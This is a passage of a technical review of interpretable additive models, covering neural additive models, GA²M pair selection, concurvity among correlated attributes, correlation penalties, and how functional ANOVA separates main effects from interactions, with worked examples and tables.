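Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks tend to smooth over jumps. They took 100 evenly spaced values of one attribute, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and generated 100 yes-or-no labels per value. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network with 1,024 standard units (ReLUs, which output zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line) still fit a fairly smooth curve to these jagged probabilities. Because the pattern was random, the test measured whether a network can fit jumps at all.

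Their solution was a new unit, ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here f is a capped ReLU, and training adjusts w and b. Because w is in the exponent, moving it from 3 to 4 increases the slope from about 20 to about 55, so a small adjustment can produce a near-vertical jump. ExU networks followed the jagged target much better. They can follow noise just as easily, so they needed restraints such as switching off random units during training and penalising large outputs.

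A NAM's curves can therefore bend smoothly or jump, depending on its units. On intensive care records, the two kinds of unit gave almost the same accuracy, but the ExU curves were visibly jumpier. Accuracy alone gave no reason to believe one set of curves over the other. The same problem arises when comparing different algorithms.

NAMs are about as accurate as EBMs. In predicting California house prices, both had a root mean squared error (RMSE, a measure of typical error that weights large errors more heavily) of about $56,000, compared with $73,000 for linear regression and $49,000 for an unrestricted neural network. The main attraction of NAMs is their flexibility, since one NAM can predict several outcomes while sharing networks between them, and it can be used as a component of a larger network.

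### Adding pairs of attributes

None of these methods can represent an interaction, such as an upper floor raising a flat's price in a building with a lift but lowering it in one without.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for pairs of attributes:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

They named the result GA²M. A reader can plot each pair term as a heat map, with one attribute on each axis and colour for the contribution. The difficulty is choosing the pairs, since 100 attributes form 4,950 of them and fitting a full term for each is slow. The researchers' FAST procedure ranks the pairs cheaply:

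1. Fit the per-attribute curves and freeze them.
2. For each pair, cut both attributes' ranges once, which gives four quadrants. Predict the residuals in each quadrant by their average.
3. Try all the combinations of cuts and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
4. Rank the pairs by that error, and fit full terms only for those at the top.

The third step is fast because the program keeps running totals of the cases and their residuals. It can get the averages for any four quadrants with a few additions and subtractions instead of going through the data again.

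In the example of the flats, suppose the four combinations of floor and lift are equally common. After the first step, the model's prices are €10,000 too low for upper floors with a lift and lower floors without one, and €10,000 too high for the other two combinations. The average residual is zero both for upper floors and for flats with a lift, so changing either curve wouldn't help. Averaging the residuals within each of the four quadrants reveals the pattern.

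FAST worked well on an artificial function of ten attributes with 11 interacting pairs. With 10,000 cases, it ranked ten of those pairs at the top and the eleventh, which interacts weakly, below a pair that doesn't interact. The ranking took less than a second, while the most accurate rival method needed almost a week. FAST did worse with 100 attributes and many interactions, needing about a million cases to produce a reasonably good ranking.

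Correlated attributes can also mislead it. When the researchers made an irrelevant attribute correlate at 0.95 with a relevant one, a false pair got into the model. Its weight shrank quickly during training, presumably because the true pair was also in the model and could account for the effect. An analyst whose data lack the relevant attribute wouldn't have that protection.

Adding pair terms closed most of the accuracy gap between GAMs and random forests, which average many large trees and allow any interaction. Compared with plain GAMs, GA²Ms reduced the error by 16% on average in regression and 19% in classification, while random forests reduced it by 17% and 21%. However, on the five datasets with the most attributes, each GA²M had 1,000 pair terms. A person can read any one of those heat maps but won't read all 1,000, so these results don't show that a model can be both that accurate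 and readable. Pair terms also change what the single-attribute curves show, because part of an attribute's effect is now in the heat maps, and there is more than one way to divide the effect between the two.

### Additive models in 2026

The main ideas came from an overlapping group of researchers. They introduced small trees as shape functions in 2012 and added pairwise interactions in 2013. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues applied the resulting models, GA²Ms, to hospital records, including the pneumonia data. Microsoft's EBM software made the method widely available, and NAMs extended it to neural networks in 2021. More recent papers deal mostly with practical problems: too many curves, gaps in the data, and curves that are too ragged to check.

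NAMs with pairs need the most curves. With 500 attributes, such a model needs more than 125,000 networks and about 850 million parameters. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) set the number of networks in advance and select their inputs during training. Each network starts with a weighted mixture of all the attributes. They gradually push the weights towards a single attribute, fix that choice and continue training. They do the same for neural basis models, which save parameters by making every curve a weighted sum of the same set of curves.

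They tested the method on six classification datasets with between 561 and 5,000 attributes. On one with 4,296 attributes, accuracy was 77.1% for an ordinary NAM, 78.0% with 500 selected curves, and 80.1% with 500 curves and 500 pairs. An EBM with pairs reached 78.3%, and XGBoost, which uses unrestricted boosted trees, reached 82.0%. On two of the six datasets, plain logistic regression was more accurate than every other method.

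Models with only 50 curves would be easier to read, but they were usually less accurate. On images of clothing, where each pixel is an attribute, a model with 50 pixels chosen during training reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for a full NAM. Choosing the 50 pixels beforehand, by how informative each was on its own, gave only 56.7%, probably because many of the most informative pixels duplicate one another. The most accurate versions still have hundreds of curves, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel means little to anyone. The researchers also say that the advantages of choosing attributes during training fade below 100 attributes, and most models that people want to read are that small.

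*Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to simplify spline GAMs for small tables. For each attribute, a candidate model either leaves it out, fits a straight line or fits a spline with its own λ. The algorithm combines and mutates the candidates over 50 generations, favouring low error, few attributes and narrow confidence intervals. On the California house prices, the most accurate model in each of five runs had an RMSE between 0.62 and 0.68 (in units of $100,000), compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for an ordinary spline GAM. In one run, the algorithm dropped house age, to which the ordinary GAM had fitted a wiggly curve.

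An EBM without pairwise terms gets about 0.55 on the same data, though with different test splits. Sharp jumps in price may explain part of the difference in score, because a smoothness penalty would blur them. Agarwal and colleagues found such jumps at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

#### Predicting across a gap

Smooth curves might have an advantage where data are missing. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built CoGA²M, a GA²M that uses splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots and includes every pair of attributes. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multi-class classification.

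The researchers then tested CoGA²M outside the training distribution. For each dataset, they used an evolutionary search to find a connected region in the middle of the data that was hard to predict from the rest. They removed that region, trained CoGA²M and LightGBM (another system of unrestricted boosted trees) on the remaining cases, and tested both on the removed ones. They measured how far R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains, fell compared with an ordinary test. R² fell less for CoGA²M on 18 of 22 datasets, by 0.25 on average. Two datasets account for more than half of that average, and the median advantage is 0.12.

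This is decent evidence that CoGA²M handles gaps in the data better, but it doesn't show why. CoGA²M differs from LightGBM both in using splines and in allowing no interactions beyond pairs, and either could be the reason. An EBM with pairs, which uses steps but has the same additive structure, would have been a useful third model. Smoothing is also a doubtful explanation, because the researchers define a smoothness penalty and then set its coefficient to zero. They acknowledge that some of their curves bend sharply where there are no data. Those bends are best treated as guesses, even if the guesses are often better than LightGBM's.

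#### Curves simple enough to audit

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to calling EBMs and NODE-GAMs (GAMs made from trees that gradient descent can train) transparent, because their curves are too irregular to audit, meaning to check against what experts know. If a curve for age has fifteen small peaks, an expert can see all of them and still not know which ones to question.

Every term in Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM) covers a pair of attributes, so the model has no separate per-attribute curves. Each term can only be a single hill or valley, with a centre, a height, a direction and four widths, so it can be steeper on one side than on the other. Training chooses the pairs much as Kishimoto and colleagues choose attributes.

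A BAM for survival on the Titanic uses a constant and three terms. One term raises the score of women in first class, one lowers the score of adults in third class, and one slightly raises the score of women travelling without a sibling or spouse. For one passenger, these add up to log-odds of −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival.

The accuracy tests used BAMs with 15 terms. For RMSE lower is better, and for AUC higher is better.

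| Dataset | Measure | EBM, curves only | BAM, 15 terms | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | RMSE | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike Sharing | RMSE | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine Quality | RMSE | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic | AUC | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult | AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike's conclusion that BAM is about as accurate as standard GAMs is fair, but BAM's only large advantage was on the bike rental data, where interactions are strong. It was slightly worse than an EBM without pairwise terms on four of the other five datasets, and on the diabetes data it did no better than logistic regression (0.825).

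I think Koike is right that a reader can see a curve without being able to check it. It is less clear whether BAM solves this problem.

The paper reports plots and accuracy scores but doesn't test whether experts find more errors in a BAM. The three-term Titanic model is easy to read, but the models in the table have 15 terms. Sex and class each appear in two of the three Titanic terms, so a reader has to combine two maps to see the whole effect of class. Because every term is a hill or a valley, a peak in a BAM may come from the chosen shape rather than the data, like the dip in a quadratic curve.

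### How the two traditions compare

Shape functions and marginal value functions have the same formula, but analysts use them differently.

| | Marginal value functions | Shape functions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | A person's rankings, choices or class assignments | Recorded outcomes, such as deaths or prices |
| What the sum stands for | The value of an option to that person | The predicted outcome, on the link function's scale |
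| Monotonicity | Usual, and part of the fitting | Optional |
| Scaling | Worst value at 0, ranges adding up to 1 | Average of 0, in units of the outcome or log-odds |
| Number of examples | Rarely more than a few dozen | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Interactions | Usually none, sometimes bonuses or penalties for a few pairs | Automatic search, with heat maps |
| Who corrects the curve | The person whose preferences it represents | An expert on the subject, if anyone |

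Whether the functions can be rescaled depends on what their sum represents. Analysts can scale marginal value functions so that their ranges add up to 1, because doubling all of them leaves the person's ranking unchanged. But doubling the constant and every shape function changes the predictions. For example, it would move a borrower's score from −1.0 to −2.0 and lower the predicted probability of default from 27% to 12%.

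Much of the difference in how interactions are handled comes from the number of examples. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and many different pairs could probably explain an analyst's eight comparisons. FAST can search all the pairs because it has thousands of residuals to average.

If a tenant says that a curve misrepresents how much they care about parking, that is close to decisive. But an expert who objects to a shape function learned from recorded outcomes is making a claim about the world, which could be wrong.

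Hsiao and colleagues show that such a correction can make a model less accurate. Their EBM for the 2011 Christchurch earthquake gave sites with very shallow groundwater a negative contribution, although wet ground should slide sideways more easily. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them. They replaced the curves for groundwater depth and strength of shaking with S-shaped ones that only fall or only rise, drew a step by hand for distance from the river, and overwrote parts of three heat maps. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80.

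They consider this drawback acceptable in a model that agrees with physics. They also suspect that the strange curves compensated for missing information about soil type. If so, the original curves may describe Christchurch well, while the edited ones may work better elsewhere. Testing this would require data from another earthquake.

### What each tradition could borrow

UTA handles this kind of correction better because it requires monotonicity during fitting, which lets the other curves adjust. Hsiao and colleagues edited three attributes' curves after training and left the rest unchanged. Refitting the whole model under the same restrictions should do at least as well on the training data, because the edited model is one of the candidates. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that GA²Ms with monotonicity constraints on selected attributes already exist.

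Constraints can also hide signs of problems in the data. If Caruana and colleagues had constrained their model so that asthma raised the predicted risk of death, they might not have noticed that the records reflected the treatment patients received. It is safer to fit the model with and without the constraint and look at where the curves differ.

MCDA analysts could also use resampling to compute error bands. Suppose an analyst is studying the person who ranked the holiday flats A, B, C, and always picks the analytic centre of the compatible functions. With both comparisons, A over B and B over C, the comfort curve is straight. With only A over B, it reaches 0.20 at the halfway point and 0.67 at the top, so it is convex. With only B over C, it reaches 0.47 and 0.67 at the same points, so it is concave. An analyst who saw all three curves would be unlikely to report that the person's preferences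 are linear.

Such bands show only how much the curve depends on particular answers or cases under one fitting rule. Lou and colleagues found that splines vary little from sample to sample but can miss real structure, so a spline may have a narrow band around the wrong shape. For marginal value functions, an analyst can also use linear programming to find the highest and lowest points that any compatible curve reaches at each value. In the flats example, comfort at the halfway point could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

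## Mathematical results on correlated attributes

A ranking of three flats contains so little information that many different marginal value functions fit it. Thousands of recorded outcomes narrow the possibilities a great deal, but if the attributes are closely related, parts of these functions can stay undetermined however many cases there are. This can happen even when the outcome involves no interactions and an additive model therefore has exactly the right form.

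### What centring fixes

Centring fixes the constants that could otherwise be shifted from one curve to another. If every combination of attribute values can occur, the predictions then determine the curves completely. To see this for two attributes, suppose that two pairs of centred curves make the same predictions, and let h₁ and h₂ be the differences between the corresponding curves. Then h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) = 0 for every combination of values. If x₂ is held fixed while x₁ varies, the second term stays the same, so the first must too. Therefore h₁ is constant, and since it averages zero, it is zero. The same argument applies to h₂, so the two pairs of curves are identical.

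This argument doesn't assume that the attributes are independent. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes, 2026) obtains unique centred curves for any number of dependent attributes, provided their joint density stays between two positive constants. So correlation alone doesn't prevent the data from determining the curves. Problems arise when some combinations of values are missing, because x₁ can then vary less while x₂ is held fixed.

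### Concurvity

The name for this trouble is concurvity, a term that Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1989. Roughly following the definition in Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, concurvity is exact if there are a constant c and functions g₁ to g_K, not all of them flat, such that

c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_K(x_K) = 0

for every case in the data. Multiply this equation by any number Δ and add it to the model:

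score = (β₀ + Δc) + [f₁(x₁) + Δg₁(x₁)] + … + [f_K(x_K) + Δg_K(x_K)]

The added terms sum to zero, so changing Δ changes the curves but not the predictions. Centring doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the g functions satisfy the same kind of equation after centring.

In the extreme case, two attributes are identical, and the data determine only the sum of their curves. The model predicts 2x whether both curves are x or the first is 5x and the second is −3x. An analyst would conclude from the first pair of curves that both attributes raise the outcome equally, but from the second pair that the second attribute lowers it.

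Checking attributes for correlation can miss concurvity. Siems and colleagues drew x₁ from a normal distribution with mean zero and set x₂ = |x₁|. These attributes are uncorrelated, because x₂ is large when x₁ is either very low or very high, yet |x₁| − x₂ is always 0. When they trained a NAM to predict x₂, it used both attributes, and the two contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

#### When only the slope is free

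Sometimes concurvity affects just one feature of the curves. Researchers who study death rates often use age, year of death (the period) and year of birth (the cohort). Year of birth is year of death minus age, so apart from birthdays

age − period + cohort = 0

An analyst can therefore add δ × age to the age curve, subtract δ × period from the period curve and add δ × cohort to the cohort curve. This tilts all three curves without changing any prediction. Gascoigne and Smith (2021), in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models*, explain that the data determine the second derivative of each curve but not its slope, because a tilt adds a straight line, which has no curvature.

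A tilt changes both the difference between two points on a curve and the curve's turning points, so neither can be relied on here, although the difference is usually the safest thing to read. A tilt does not change how much more the curve rises over one interval than over another of the same length. The data can therefore show, for instance, whether the age curve rises more from 60 to 70 than from 50 to 60.

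Even this depends on how the records are grouped. With five-year age groups and single calendar years, the modeller computes the cohort number as the year minus five times the age group number. Period and cohort then always differ by a multiple of five, so any pattern that repeats every five years has the same value for both. Adding the pattern to the period curve and subtracting it from the cohort curve leaves the fitted values unchanged. Gascoigne and Smith show a cycle of this kind in a period curve fitted to simulated data, and they remove such cycles with a penalty on the second derivative. This is sensible, but the penalty rules out a five-year cycle in mortality without evidence from the death records.

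### Almost identical attributes

Exact concurvity is unusual unless one attribute is computed from others. More often, one attribute is only close to a function of the others. The centred curves are then unique, but the data may determine them very poorly.

Suppose a hospital records blood pressure in the left arm and the right arm, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.99. The outcome is 0.2 times the left reading plus 0.2 times the right reading plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst fits a straight line for each arm. The variance of each estimated slope is approximately

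σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of patients and ρ the correlation. With 1,000 patients, each slope has a standard error of 0.22, seven times what it would be if the readings were uncorrelated. The sum of the slopes has a standard error of only 0.03. So the analyst learns that the slopes add up to about 0.4, but in more than a third of such samples one of them comes out negative.

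The mistake would barely change the error on a test set. A model with slopes of 0.4 and 0 has an RMSE of 1.0004, compared with 1 for the true model. *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) gives an early example of the same problem with curves instead of straight lines. In its simulations with 10 or 20 attributes, only one of seven methods predicted noticeably worse as concurvity increased.

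A better check is to look for near-concurvity directly. *Kernel Additive Principal Components* (2015) describes a search for the sum of curves that varies least over the data, with the curves scaled so that their separate variances add up to 1. The smallest variance is 1 if the attributes are independent and 0 if there is exact concurvity. For the two arms it is 0.01, if the readings are normally distributed.

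Ferrere and colleagues' theorem leads to the same warning. They prove that, under their conditions, the total squared error of the curves shrinks as fast as the prediction error as the data grow. But the constants in this guarantee get worse as the density of the rarest combination of values falls. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the blood-pressure readings, because a very high left reading practically never comes with a very low right one. Ferrere and colleagues call the density condition restrictive.

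#### Flexible curves make it worse

More flexible curves give one attribute more ways to imitate another. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a large enough network can match another attribute's contribution at every training case, even if the match would fail on new cases. The concurvity is then exact on the training data. In a NAM, if an attribute has a different value in every training case, a sufficiently jagged curve for it can match any other attribute's contribution, whether or not the two are correlated. More data may restore identifiability, but Pfeuffer and colleagues note that how much is needed depends on how flexible the network is.

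Smoothness penalties can help make the fitted curves unique, as well as keeping noise out of them. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) recalls Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani's proof that curves fitted with quadratic penalties, such as the usual spline penalty, are unique if there is no concurvity.

With moderate correlation and plenty of data, the curves can be quite stable. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to California house prices in four ways, three with neural networks and one with small trees. The curves matched wherever there were many cases and diverged only in the sparse tails. Average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco warns that their curves may match across methods partly because all four methods favour smooth curves.

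That is possible, but a correlation of 0.8 isn't very high for this purpose. By the formula above, it makes the standard error of a slope only two thirds larger, which matters little with 20,000 cases. At 0.99 the same dataset would be a much harder test.

### Seven attributes, two explanations

Zhang and colleagues show what strong concurvity does to an explanation, using an artificial system that Kovács published in 2022. Attributes 1, 2 and 3 are random numbers between 0 and 1. The rest follow from them, with a little noise added to each:

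- x₄ = x₂³ + x₃²
- x₅ = x₃²
- x₆ = x₂² + x₄²
- x₇ = x₁ × x₂

The outcome is

y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆)

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only attributes 1, 5 and 6 appear in this formula. But x₅ is almost exactly x₃², so a curve of x₃⁶ can replace the curve of x₅³.

Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on different sets of attributes, five times per set. The average test error (RMSE) was 0.528 with attributes 1, 5 and 6; 0.539 with attributes 1, 3 and 6; and 0.521 with all seven. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.01, so these results give little reason to prefer one set to another. Yet models trained on the first set include an effect for attribute 5 and none for attribute 3, while those trained on the second do the reverse.

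Better training wouldn't separate the errors of the two sets by much. With perfect curves, the error would be 0.500 for the set with attribute 5 and about 0.503 for the set with attribute 3.

The second model is partly right, because attribute 3 does affect the outcome, in part through attribute 5. The model would mislead someone who could change attribute 5 directly, because its prediction would stay the same while the outcome changed. Someone who could change only attribute 3 might find it more useful than the first model, although it would still leave out the part of the effect that goes through attributes 4 and 6.

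### Penalising correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues propose to choose among the equivalent models during training. They add a penalty to the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + λR

R = (2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ |corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|

The sum runs over all pairs of attributes, so R is the average absolute correlation between two contributions. It is 0 if all the contributions are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. The penalty works for any additive model that gradient descent can train, such as a NAM.

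If contributions are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The sum can then be constant only if each variance is zero, which means every curve is flat. Contributions that vary can therefore cancel, as 5x and −3x partly do, only if some of them are correlated.

#### Simulated data

In the simplest test, the outcome was x₁ and a second attribute had no effect of its own. When the two attributes were independent, the penalty made no difference. When they were identical, the NAM used both without the penalty. With the penalty, it used mostly one, which varied from run to run. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised NAM was more likely to pick the right attribute, x₁.

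The forecasting program NeuralProphet, a less artificial case, adds up separate cycles for the time of day and the time of week, each built from waves. The seventh weekly wave repeats every 24 hours, so it is also a daily wave, and any amount of it can be moved from one cycle to the other without changing their sum. By default, the program stops at three weekly waves, which avoids the overlap but fits some data badly. With 400 waves for each cycle, Siems and colleagues got a close fit in which large daily and weekly swings cancelled each other. The penalty removed most of this cancellation and increased the error only slightly.

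Another experiment used the seven-attribute system, with 20 runs per method. The table gives the importance of each attribute in each method's best-fitting model. R² is measured on test data and averaged over the runs.

| Attribute | In the formula for y? | No penalty | Correlation penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
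| 6 | Yes | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| 2 | No | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| 3 | No | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 4 | No | 0.066 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 7 | No | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| R² | | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Siems and colleagues conclude that their penalty identifies the three right attributes, since these rank highest. But attribute 2 is close behind attribute 5, and an analyst who didn't know the answer would probably keep four attributes. The L1 penalty, a standard way of shrinking unneeded terms towards zero, separates the right attributes from the others more clearly here, though it hardly reduces the correlation between contributions.

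#### Real data

On six real datasets, the penalty lowered R with what Siems and colleagues consider little loss of accuracy. The loss is clearest on the California house prices, where R fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 and the average RMSE over 60 runs rose from about $58,000 to $64,000. That increase isn't trivial, since it is about a third of the advantage that NAMs had over linear regression in Agarwal and colleagues' tests.

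In return, the penalty made the curves easier to read. It shrank the contributions of population and number of households, which had been large and had mostly cancelled each other out. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other attributes, barely changed.

The importance scores also varied less between runs overall, but for closely related pairs they fell into two groups. Latitude was important in some runs and longitude in others, and the same happened with bedrooms and households. A single run with the penalty would show one attribute in each pair as clearly more important, but another run could show the opposite.

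### Uncorrelated contributions can still mislead

Zhang and colleagues object that contributions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. They generated outcomes from

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

where the attributes are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. As they increased λ, the contributions of the two attributes became less correlated but kept a strong nonlinear relationship, so it was still hard to say what each attribute contributed.

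The minimum in this example is an interaction, which complicates reading the effect of each attribute. The same formula can be written as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|, where the line for each attribute rises instead of falling. Which version shows the "real" effect of x₁ depends on the rule used to separate main effects from interactions, such as functional ANOVA.

The objection also holds without interactions. Let x₁ and x₂ be identical, with a standard normal distribution, and let the outcome equal x₁. These curves predict it perfectly:

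- f₁(x₁) = 0.5x₁ + 0.354x₁²
- f₂(x₂) = 0.5x₂ − 0.354x₂²

The squared terms cancel. The value 0.354 (1/√8) makes the correlation between the contributions zero, so the penalty is also zero. But the first curve has a minimum at about −0.7 and the second has a maximum at about 0.7, although the true relationship is a straight line. Swapping the curves gives a second perfect model with zero penalty, so the penalty doesn't make the curves unique, even in the case that motivates it.

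Training may rarely produce curves like these, since in Siems and colleagues' tests one of two identical attributes usually accounted for most of their combined contribution. Still, their plots for identical attributes show uncorrelated contributions with an obvious nonlinear relationship.

Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising nonlinear dependence too, for example with a measure called HSIC. This would rule out the valley and the hill. But two smooth functions of the same number can't be independent unless one of them is flat, so the stricter penalty would force the model to drop one of the duplicates, and the data can't determine which.

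Another problem is that the true contributions may be correlated. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the attributes have a correlation of 0.9. The right curves are two lines with a slope of 1, and their contributions also have a correlation of 0.9. If the curves must be straight, the only way to remove the correlation is to flatten one of them. The best remaining model gives x₁ a slope of 1.9 and x₂ a slope of 0, but still explains 95% of the variation. A reader who takes 1.9 as the effect of x₁ with x₂ held fixed overestimates it by almost a factor of two. Pfeuffer and colleagues object more generally that forcing contributions to be uncorrelated changes which effect the model estimates.

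### Automating a decision and learning from data

Zhang and colleagues think one stable model may be enough for automating a decision, which is reasonable as long as the attributes stay as closely related as they were in the training data. If two formerly identical attributes become 2.0 and 2.1, the curves x and x predict 4.1, while 5x and −3x predict 3.7. Large curves that cancel out turn small discrepancies between attributes into large errors. The best argument for the penalty seems to be that it prevents this, even if the chosen curves aren't true.

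Stable decisions are less reassuring if they have to be explained. A lender could choose arbitrarily between two nearly duplicate attributes and make almost the same decisions, but a refused applicant would get a different explanation depending on which attribute the training run kept.

A stable model can be worse than an unstable one for learning about the world, because an analyst who sees curves change from run to run can at least tell that something is undetermined. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several near-optimal models instead of one. When only two or three attributes are involved, it may be simpler to report their combined contribution, which the data determine much better than they determine each curve.

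To separate the attributes' effects, an analyst needs cases in which the attributes differ. In the blood-pressure example, recruiting patients so that the correlation between the arms falls from 0.99 to 0.9 would improve the estimated slopes about as much as recruiting nearly ten times as many ordinary patients.

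## Mathematical results on interactions

Correlated attributes make curves uncertain because some combinations of values are rare or missing. Interactions cause a different problem, which remains even if every combination is common and the analyst knows all of the model's predictions exactly. When attributes interact, a curve can show only an average of an attribute's effects, and someone has to choose which average to use and how much of each prediction to assign to the interaction.

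### One function, three explanations

Suppose two drugs are harmless separately, but taking both adds 1 to a risk score. If each attribute is 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for everyone else, the score is the logical function AND. A model can represent it with a constant, a main effect for each drug and a small table for the interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that such a function can be written with very different tables. Here are three versions of the drug score, named after the logical function in the interaction table (XOR is "exactly one of the two"):

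| Version | Constant | Main effect, drug not taken | Main effect, drug taken | Interaction, neither drug | Interaction, one drug | Interaction, both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Centred XOR | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

All three versions give every patient the same score, so more data can't distinguish between them. But a reader of the main effects would conclude from the first version that neither drug has an effect, from the second that each adds 1, and from the third that each adds 0.5. A modeller could even make the first drug look protective by subtracting 5 from its main effect and adding 5 to the matching row of the table.

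Centring each term doesn't help here, although it is enough for an additive model whose attributes can occur in every combination. If all four combinations of the two drugs are equally common, the centred AND version still has flat main effects, while the centred OR version has main effects of −0.5 and +0.5.

Continuous attributes have the same problem. Take the function

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

in which each attribute seems to have a main effect with a slope of 1. The same function is

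y = −1 + (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)

and now the main effects have vanished. The reason is that the slope of x₁ is 1 + x₂, so it changes with x₂. If a modeller writes the interaction as (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β), the main effect of x₁ gets the slope that applies when x₂ = β. This slope is 1 when β is 0 and 0 when β is −1. In the usual form of a regression with a product term, β is 0, so the coefficient of x₁ is its slope for a case with x₂ = 0, even if x₂ is body weight and no such case exists.

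### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA removes this freedom. Given a distribution of the data, it splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions in exactly one way. Let w(x₁, x₂) be the share of cases with a given combination of values. The interaction f₁₂ has to satisfy

- Σ w(x₁, x₂) f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0 for every value of x₁, summing over x₂
- Σ w(x₁, x₂) f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0 for every value of x₂, summing over x₁

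Every row and every column of the interaction table must have a weighted average of zero. Each main effect must also average zero, which is ordinary centring. Similar conditions apply to interactions among three or more attributes.

These conditions move everything a main effect can express out of the interaction table and into the main effect, which minimises the interaction's variance. If the four combinations are equally common, the drug score then has only one permitted form, the centred XOR version. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, α and β must both be 0 if the attributes are independent and have mean zero.

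Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent attributes, and Stone and later Hooker extended it to dependent ones. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and gives an explicit formula for the functions that can appear in each term. It assumes that the joint density stays between two positive constants, which also makes the centred curves of an additive model unique. With dependent attributes, an interaction is uncorrelated with the main effects of its attributes, but those main effects can be correlated with one another.

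### Purification, step by step

For models made of small trees, Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition with a procedure they call purification. It works on an interaction table as follows:

1. Take the weighted average of each row. Subtract it from the row and add it to the main effect of the attribute that labels the rows.
2. Do the same for each column and the other attribute.
3. Repeat until all the row and column averages are zero.
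4. Centre the main effects and add what this removes to the constant.

Each step leaves the predictions unchanged because whatever it subtracts from one term, it adds to another. If the model has terms that each involve three attributes, the procedure starts with those and moves their averages into the terms for pairs.

In the AND version of the drug score with equal weights, the row for patients without drug 1 is (0, 0), and the row for patients with it is (0, 1). The row averages, 0 and 0.5, become drug 1's main effect, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. These become drug 2's main effect, and subtracting them leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), so every row and column averages zero. Centring drug 1's main effect makes it −0.25 or 0.25 also, and leaves a constant of 0.25.

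One round is enough whenever the attributes are independent. In tests on random tables, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first round brought the averages close to zero in other cases too, and they give a proof that what is left at least halves each round. That bound can't hold for strongly correlated attributes. Suppose half the patients take each drug and the correlation between the two attributes is 0.99. After one round, drug 1 has an effect of 0.995 and drug 2 an effect of 0.01. All the remaining averages are below 0.005, so a program with a loose tolerance would stop. But each further round removes only 2% of what is left, and after a couple of hundred rounds both drugs have an effect of about 0.5. An analyst who stops early therefore attributes almost the whole effect to whichever attribute was processed first.

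### The same function in another population

Now suppose 90% of patients take drug 2, half take drug 1, and the two choices are independent. The score is still 1 for patients who take both drugs and 0 for everyone else. The row averages are 0 and 0.9, so the effect of drug 1 is 0.9 instead of 0.5. In a hospital where only 10% of patients take drug 2, the effect would be 0.1.

All of these numbers are correct, because a main effect depends on both the function and the population. Drug 1 harms only patients who also take drug 2, so its main effect, which is the average harm, grows as more patients take both drugs. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) explicitly uses the distribution of the training data as the population.

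Interactions weaken one of the safest ways to read a curve, which is to compare two of its points. Without interactions, the population affects only the curve's height, but with them it also affects the difference between two points. Two hospitals that use the same model should therefore expect different main effects if their patients differ, and a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere should recompute the curves for its own patients before reading them.

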